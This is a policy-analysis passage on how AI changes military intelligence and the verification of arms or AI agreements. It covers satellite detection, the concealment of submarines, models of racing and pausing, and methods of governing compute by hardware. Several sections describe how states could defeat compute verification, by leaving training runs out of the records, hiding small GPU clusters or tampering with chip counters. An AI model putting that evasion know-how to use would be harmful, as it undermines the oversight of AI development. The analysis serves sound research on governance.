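The clearest change is in reading satellite images, which used to require an analyst for every picture. In June 2025 the satellite company Maxar announced a contract to detect aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars automatically for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images for the US government. Maxar is due to deliver the results within hours of each picture being taken, according to *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025).

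Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that, according to the NGA's commercial chief, 85 to 90% of the Luno contracts awarded so far used some form of AI. The agency recently exercised a $22 million option on another contract, which covers monitoring ships that transfer cargo at sea or hide their movements (Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*). The US military has also bought commercial images of the Chinese fleet (Novelly, 2026, *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*). Companies can sell similar images to governments that have no spy satellites.

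Public accounts of these contracts give prices and delivery times but no error rates, so the gain in speed is better documented than any gain in accuracy. But software can save a lot of work without being very accurate. Suppose it scans 10,000 sites a day, of which 20 contain a missile launcher. It catches 95% of the launchers, missing one, and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other sites. Analysts then check 119 sites instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, their daily work falls from 833 hours to about ten.

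Combining different kinds of evidence is harder. In the MA-Bench tests of military planning, models met fewer of the requirements that depended on combining several facts than of those they could meet from a single document. Intelligence agencies must also be able to use the tools. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) lists NGA's priorities as more money for computing and a staff that knows more about AI and trusts it more.

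### Social and technological secrets

AI might also uncover secrets that no satellite or spy has seen, by inferring them from unprotected information. Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secrets. Social secrets are facts about the human world, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. They stay secret because of security measures and because people are hard to predict. Technological secrets are knowledge about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a clever use of physics in a weapon.

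Outsiders can rediscover a secret technology on their own. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but researchers elsewhere also discovered it and published it. A capable AI system could do the same with other secrets, without theft or bribery. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years, and weapon designs indefinitely. If outsiders would have needed 50 years to rediscover a design, AI that made their research ten times as fast would let them do it in five years.

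AI could infer social secrets from routine behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that American operations follow patterns that enemies could use to find them. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, AI might approximate what ministers said in private even if nobody leaked it.

A state can use AI to infer a rival's social secrets or rediscover its technological ones, but the social inferences are less reliable. The state can run a rediscovered algorithm to see if it works, but it cannot check a guess about the rival's cabinet until the rival acts. Unlike the physics behind a weapon, the rival's routines can also change, and the rival can stage misleading ones.

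### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Missile submarines are the most important case because three NATO countries and Russia rely on them being hard to find. If one side could find all of the other's missile submarines, crisis stability would decrease.

Searchers find submarines mostly by listening for them. According to TRT World's *Tracking US subs may be formidable*, both the United States and China have laid networks of underwater microphones near their coasts and important bases, and these mainly pick up propulsion noise. Other detectors measure the tiny disturbance a metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field.

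The argument that submarines will no longer be able to hide rests on these signals, which exist but are faint. Researchers have long worked on using AI to separate them from background noise and to combine several types of signal. Cheap underwater drones can carry sensors to more places and collect data that improves models of how the sea behaves. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) reports that the US Navy aims to deploy more than 50 data-gathering gliders around the world, and describes undersea warfare as changing gradually and then suddenly.

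AI may also speed up the underlying science. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, and AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. In their scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. At the end of its service life, America's last planned Columbia-class submarine would face detection science 50 years ahead of what its designers could expect. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why a fleet built to last for decades is vulnerable if science speeds up.

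The case against this is mainly physical. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. A hull's magnetic signal, for example, fades with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. If that raises the range from 500 metres to 5 kilometres, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take about 12,700 sensors instead of 1.27 million, but that is still a very large number to place and maintain in deep water.

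The sensors also have to transmit what they find. In O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), Bruce Jones of Brookings says physics limits how far and fast underwater drones can travel and how much they can communicate. If a drone's report takes six hours to arrive, a submarine moving at 10 knots can be anywhere within 111 kilometres of where the drone detected it. Large drones have also been slow to arrive, with the US Navy's Orca about five years late and the Manta Ray, another American design, a decade away from use.

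Submarines can also become harder to detect. Hindustan Times' *America's submarine dominance is under threat* reports that American submariners used to joke about noisy Chinese boats but are now alarmed by the quieter ones China is developing. If a quieter hull halves the range at which a microphone can detect it, the searcher needs four times as many microphones to cover the same area. The US Navy has asked industry for ways to reduce seven kinds of signal that its submarines give off, including sound and chemical traces.

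An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment. If B has four at sea and A has a 50% chance of locating each one, A finds all four only 6% of the time. At 90%, A finds them all 66% of the time, which still leaves a one in three chance of retaliation. These figures assume that A's failures are independent, but a breakthrough that works against one submarine would probably work against its sister ships, so the protection B gets from having several submarines could disappear suddenly.

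At present, the stronger case is that submarines in deep water can stay hidden. They are much easier to attack in port or on the surface. Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) describes the navy's search for defences against drones, mines and shoulder-fired rockets. Older Chinese missile submarines are reportedly louder than American ones, so better listening technology would expose China's deterrent first.

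### What AI hides

AI could let a state do research inside a data centre, without the thousands of scientists who used to make such work visible. A rival may see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but these look much the same whether the computers are designing a battery or looking for weaknesses in the rival's radar. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI could therefore make a state's secrets easier to discover and its own discoveries harder for others to see; both could happen in the same small data centre.

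A capability that exists as software is also hard to count. Twenty new bombers need hangars, but an operator can copy a program for breaking into networks thousands of times without building anything. A general-purpose model may be able to break into networks even if nobody trained it to, and its owner may not know until somebody tests it.

Even when companies sell their models openly, rivals see only the released versions. Suppose a company releases a model in June that its staff have used since January. A foreign government that tests it in June learns what the company could do five months earlier. If performance on some task doubles every four months, the company's internal model is by then about 2.4 times as good at that task as the released one. With faster development, the same delay would hide a larger gap.

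AI may also make deception cheaper. In the Second World War, the Allies used inflatable tanks and false radio traffic to mislead Germany about where they would land. AI can now write false messages and forge supporting documents in large numbers. Physical decoys still cost money, but a state that obtains a commercial detection program can use it to test decoys before deploying them.

In the earlier example, analysts had 119 alarms a day to check. If B sets out 500 decoys that fool the software half the time, the number of alarms rises to 369 and the work from ten hours to 31, which is still far less than reading every image would take. A second kind of sensor helps analysts spot decoys, since a fake launcher that looks right in a photograph may give off the wrong heat. Forged documents are a harder problem, because a true leak is less useful once officials know how easily somebody could have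 invented it.

AI makes large physical build-ups easier to see, especially on land, but advances in software and research may become harder to see. A government can therefore have a clear view of its rival's shipyards and still badly misjudge its progress in software and research, where the competition matters most.

### A race in which news of a stop travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how much visibility rivals need before they will stop a dangerous race. The model again has two firms. Both advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. While either is still advancing, a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits occurs at rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

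In the simplest version, as in the model of pacing, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own technology and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and r is the discount rate. If λ is larger than α, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. When each firm can see the other's decisions immediately, both stop as soon as the technology is dangerous enough for λ to exceed α, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and follow.

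Now suppose that news of a stop arrives at random, at a detection rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or stopped last month. With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each outcome is worth the following multiple of a firm's current yearly profit:

| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
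| One stops and the other never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 for the one that stops |

A firm that stops first gets a payoff between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival learns that it has stopped. Stopping first is better than racing forever when ω, the rate at which the rival learns this, exceeds rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 here. If time is measured in years, the average lag must be shorter than 15 years. If the lag is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although both would get more than eight times as much by stopping together. There are also equilibria in which they do stop.

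The limit is fifteen years when the firms are patient and the disaster they race towards arrives after a year on average. If they discounted the future at 100% a year, the limit would be 18 months.

When news travels faster than the limit, the race ends, but perhaps late. Each firm waits for the other to stop first, because the one that stops second gains a small lead. This is called a war of attrition. The lead is worth little if news arrives quickly, while every extra month of racing hurts both firms a lot, so they cannot hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. The overshoot is how far the technology goes past the point where instant news would have stopped it. With the numbers above, their formula puts it at no more than about five months of development on average if news takes a week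 on average, and 15 days if it takes a day.

### Why better detection can first destroy a stop

The firms have so far trusted each other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm fear that its rival will race whatever happens. The result depends on how likely the firm thinks it is that the rival is rational. There are three zones:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
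- With intermediate trust, rational firms may both stop at once or both race for ever. Either outcome is stable.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, which limits how often two rational firms race for ever.

Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. Take the same numbers and suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 9 to 100, a chance of about 8.3%. (So little trust can be enough because a joint stop is so much better than a race.) The table gives the expected value of each choice:

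| Average lag | Stop now, as a rational rival does | Race until news of the rival's stop arrives | Stop first, while the rival waits for news | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Cutting the detection lag from four years to one eliminates the early stop. With a four-year lag, waiting to confirm that a rival has stopped means years of extra danger, so a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now does best by stopping too. With a one-year lag, confirmation comes soon enough to be worth waiting for, so both firms wait. Neither stops first, because doing so is worth only 1.07.

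When the lag is six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon, which makes stopping first slightly better than racing for ever. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the lag falls below about seven months. The joint stop breaks down when the lag falls below about 28 months.

The recovery is weak at first. When detection takes six months, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing for ever is at most 90%. Even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30%. If each firm thought the other had an even chance of being rational, the limit with six-month detection would be under 1%. A modest increase in trust can therefore lower the limit more than a large improvement in sensors.

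Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal when applying it to states. First, the news in the model is proof that the rival has stopped, which is harder to get than a picture of its activity. Satellites may confirm that a shipyard is empty, but a data centre may keep running for other work after dangerous research there has ended. Second, stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, the threat to resume might prolong the race or make an even earlier stop possible.

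### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Some earlier models examine what happens when rivals learn how capable they are, rather than whether they have stopped. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team building an AI has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's safety level. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team to lose. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

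For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

In one model of an AI race, a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and two teams that know they are level both cut safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But most of the extra danger comes from teams learning about themselves. Also learning about the rival adds only two percentage points to the danger when enmity is high, and reduces it when enmity is lower. So even in this model, spying on a rival is not clearly harmful.

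Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20.

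States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort gave an uncertain advantage, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. If AI development has reached a stage similar to that of the bomb in 1942, openness between close rivals is riskier than it was a few years ago.

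The historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and it built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better visibility would have prevented the original mistake, as the model suggests. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, even though it knew it was well ahead.

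These models reach different conclusions from *Racing to Ruin* mainly because they consider different information. A firm that learns its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too, whereas a state that learns its rival is level has a reason to hurry. In both information models, each side also chooses its safety level once and cannot adjust it after seeing the other's choice. A government that wants restraint therefore gains most from seeing what its rival is doing about safety and development. It may gain little, or even lose, from knowing exactly who is ahead, but in practice the same satellite or spy often reveals both kinds of information.

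### Preventive war when build-ups are hard to see

Poor visibility can also lead to war before a race is finished. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that can invest in arms that would greatly shift the balance of power. If its rival is certain to see the investment, the rival would attack before the arms were ready, so the state doesn't invest and peace holds. If the rival might miss the investment, the state is tempted to arm in secret so that the rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

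Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has a secret programme. A loses 60 if B completes it and 20 if A launches a preventive attack, so A should attack if the probability of a programme is above one third. A's sensors, which would detect a programme 30% of the time, find nothing. That lowers the probability only to 41%, so A attacks, even though there is a 59% chance that B has no programme. If the sensors would have detected a programme 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%, and A waits. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of suspected weapons programmes that inspectors could not find afterwards.

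Better sensors protect states that are not arming, because a lack of evidence becomes a good reason to believe them. AI may provide this reassurance for missile bases and shipyards. It provides much less for research inside a data centre, where A would expect to find nothing whether or not B was arming. A preventive attack is also less attractive there, since B may have copies of its software elsewhere and A may not know which building to hit. But if A believes that B is close to a decisive advantage, A may still choose to attack rather than wait, even with a poor chance of success.

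## Verification: the cost of checking an agreement

Verification means checking, under agreed terms, that a party keeps an agreement. Unlike monitoring, it usually requires the rival to help by declaring its sites, admitting inspectors or handing over records. A state can learn little about what runs inside a rival's data centres unless the rival lets it look. Satellites and spies remain useful for finding sites that the rival did not declare.

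People who propose rules for AI often borrow from nuclear verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian by watching for missing nuclear material. Under an arms control treaty, rivals check each other, which is harder because each side expects the other to remember whatever it sees and use it in a war.

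### When inspectors see too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms when a deal would leave both sides better off. Fearon asked a similar question about war. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat secretly. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it refuses because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat it in a war.

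In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to check that it doesn't. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that A is likely enough to catch B cheating that B prefers to comply. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that what A learns isn't so useful that A would rather break the deal and exploit it.

Suppose B gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 15 if A catches it. B then complies if the chance of detection is at least 40%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 12 to A. (These figures and those in the table are invented.)

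| Access for A | Chance that A detects cheating | What A could gain by exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 10% | 5 |
| Declared sites | 30% | 8 |
| Suspect sites, after notice | 50% | 11 |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 15 |

Only inspections of suspect sites with advance notice meet both requirements. If B keeps other military secrets at the same sites, the last column might read 5, 10, 14 and 20, and then no level of access would meet both.

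Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A would notice a breakout at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would not make A more vulnerable. This result depends on A being able to reward B's restraint with concessions on other disputes.

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

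Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could track warships from the shipyard onward, but limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would show France how few arms Britain had to honour its promise to protect France. In the 1980s, the United States proposed that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles allow inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The eventual treaty relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

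Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, they chose the cases themselves, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category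 that needed on-site inspections.

Better analysis might have given inspectors a better chance of finding a secret test with fewer visits. Suppose 70 suspicious tremors occurred each year and one of them was a test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find the test 4% of the time with three visits and 10% of the time with seven. If better analysis ruled out all but 14 of the tremors, they would find it 21% of the time with three visits, about twice as often as with seven visits before, while exposing fewer Soviet sites.

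### Three ways AI could help

AI and related computing tools could ease the trade-off in at least three ways:

| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaks | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that analyses inspection data | That activity looks permitted or suspicious | Whatever is in the data | Works where operators cooperate |
| A trusted system that answers only yes or no | That the records it received obey the rule | Little per answer, more over many questions | On sale to businesses, unproven between hostile states |
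| Chips that attest to their own use | What those particular chips ran | Little by design, though patterns may show | Needs years of development |

The first tool mostly saves inspectors' time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from operators who had nothing to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, a data centre running 10,000 of them a week would produce 500 false alarms. Each would give the inspecting state a reason to ask for a closer look, which the inspected state wants to avoid.

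Simple physical measurements have a similar weakness. An operator cannot easily falsify readings from a meter on the power cable, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit undeclared computing only weakly. The limit is much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work, but they may then need access to the code and data that a company most wants to protect.

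A yes-or-no system is the digital version of the missile sensor. Both sides examine and seal a computer, which then reads the operator's full records and reports only whether they comply with the rule. Companies already sell part of this technology as confidential computing, which hides a customer's data even from the firm that runs the machines. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes its spread from ordinary processors to AI chips, and an OpenAI system that automatically reviews private data for safety problems and releases only signals defined in advance.

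Such a system can check only the records it receives, so an operator who leaves out a training run may still pass. An inspector can also use repeated yes-or-no questions to learn an exact figure. By asking whether a site has more than 500 chips, then more than 250, and so on, the inspector can find the exact number among 1,000 possibilities in ten answers. An agreement therefore needs to fix the questions in advance. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure* argues that users should be able to inspect everything a confidential system discloses, and a state under inspection would want the same right.

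Each side also has to believe that the other did not tamper with the sealed computer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this problem by recording the traffic in and out of a data centre without a processor that both sides must trust. The recording provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but checking whether that was allowed still requires other methods.

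### Chips that report on themselves

In attestation, a chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement about what it has run, so that others can check which chip made the statement and that nobody has changed it. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if somebody opens it. The processor could prove how the chip was used and block uses that an agreement forbids.

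Rival blocs would worry about hidden weaknesses in the processor's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs could design it together, or that each could build its own version and every chip could carry both. The chip would lock if the two versions disagreed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's version, though both would still have to trust the casing around the processors.

Another proposal is to check finished chips at random. If inspectors take apart one chip in 1,000, a cheater who needs 1,000 altered chips has a 63% chance of being caught at that stage. One who needs 100 has only a 10% chance, and stealing a finished AI model may take only one altered chip. The checks therefore protect much better against a large secret training run than against theft.

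Some chips already count their own operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and a hostile operator could interfere with them. An agreement would also have to register older chips that lack guarantee processors, or watch them by other means. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does with its seals and cameras, rather than impossible.

### Better analysis can also be better spying

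Daley argues that an AI system good enough to find a forbidden training run in inspection data will also find other information in that data. A series of reports that each contain little information might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. An inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data in five years, using better AI.

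He describes a loop in which a state that fears such inferences releases less data, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. Better AI can therefore make inspections more effective but harder to agree on.

Whether this happens depends on which AI increases faster: the chance of detecting cheating or the amount A could gain from what it discovers. Suppose AI raises the chance of detection by half at each level of access in the earlier table. Visits to declared sites now catch 45% of cheating, which is enough to deter it, so B no longer has to open suspect sites. If AI also raises A's potential gain from its discoveries by a quarter, from 8 to 10 at declared sites, the deal holds with less intrusion than before. If the gain rises by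 60%, to 12.8, A would rather exploit what it learns, and no level of access works.

Daley gives no measurements of either effect and says nobody knows whether checks on AI can withstand a state that tries to defeat them. His remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design each check so that the inspecting side learns only whether the other side complied, and the inspected side can confirm what information left the building. This makes AI more useful as a shared filter that both sides have examined than as a tool each side runs at home on the other's raw data. But no filter can stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

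Panda and McKeon draw a similar lesson from nuclear history, where technology sometimes limited verification but politics was the main obstacle. They warn against planning around the worst case, because a government that insists on catching every conceivable violation will never find a treaty good enough. They also stress definitions. An agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, for example, must specify whether two smaller runs that feed into the same model count as one.

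The advice to start the technical work before an agreement looks likely has a good precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks the work on AI cannot take that long and suggests short rounds of joint testing that begin unofficially.

### How long a verified pause could last

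Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a detailed proposal for a verified pause. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Research would also be open to view.

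Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries would keep to a pause of this kind. One country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either might secretly start again. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Break out without a timely response | 3.2 |
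| Both race | 1.0 |
| Keep pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring might change it. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme, and let w be the response window in months. The probability of catching a breakout within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If the breakout is caught, the rival restarts and both race, so the country that broke out gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

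The deterrence bound is the least monitoring that makes honesty worthwhile. Complying must pay at least as much as the gamble, so

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw),

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring.

The participation bound is the most monitoring that the countries will accept. Each gives up 27m and gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

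At the lower bound, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter one, because the countries have so much to lose by returning to a race. A government that wanted a 90% chance would have to give up 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan's agreement can therefore make cheating unattractive, but it can't make a breakout unlikely to succeed if someone tries one anyway.

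### Why the window shrinks

The response window for a breakout by the follower is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first but slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

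During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. After two years, a secret programme would start with four times the research capacity. A simplified version of the model, in which speeds stay constant during the catch-up, shows the effect. Catch-up time is then

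ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With δ = 0.133 and u = 3.9, the catch-up takes 12 months. Four times as much research capacity cuts u to about 1, and the catch-up then takes 5.1 months. It does not fall to a quarter because extra chips do nothing for diffusion. The full model gives 5.74 months.

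| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from pausing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, neither country would agree to pay for enough monitoring, although neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed. Other assumptions move that date:

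| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

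Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan lowers the assumed risk of disaster during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and breaking out less tempting. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is set by the pause's scheduled end at month 36. A secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

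### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgments. When he replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's own, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The model also treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. But in the same scenario, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it restarts with far more research capacity. The follower's lead would therefore be brief, and would matter only if the follower could do something decisive with it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, as in *Racing to Ruin*.

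The direction of Gan's result is more convincing than the dates, because a breakout gets faster if chips accumulate during a pause. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would therefore keep catch-up time at 12 months or slightly more.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security from transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman ignore the resources because inspection budgets have usually been tiny compared with spending on arms. In Gan's example, monitoring takes 57% of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If past treaties are a guide, that share is much too high and timing may hardly matter. But if exposing secrets hurt each country as much as Gan's monitoring costs it, the total cost would double, which would rule out the agreement from the start. Nobody has measured the cost of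 checking an AI agreement, although it matters more than any other number in the debate.

### Counting missiles and counting chips

Limits on AI will probably cost more to check than limits on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles. A missile silo also stays in place and has no civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. According to Daley's summary, the paper contrasts silos with biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because they are easy to see but it is hard to tell what they are used for.

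The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) in effect replies that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That may be true of a dedicated government project, but it is less plausible if the most capable systems come from companies that train them on the same clusters they use to serve customers.

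Smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, because of its large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The evidence for the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public records also don't identify the owners of about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips.

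How worrying this is depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals they compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but the numbers range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster would reach those limits after:

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
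| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors enforcing the strictest limit would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips, which current methods often miss. At the loosest limit, they could focus on clusters of around 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. As algorithms improve, the same results take fewer operations, so the limit would have to fall and the search would get harder.

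Coe and Vaynman note that holding a state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less checking than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. A complete pause resembles a limit of zero. An agreement that only required each side to announce its large training runs, the example Daley works through, would need much less inspection, but it would also restrain each side much less.

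### What is ready

Ansari describes international proposals for controlling AI through hardware as conceptual or in early negotiation. He rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are usable today, but no one has built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip.

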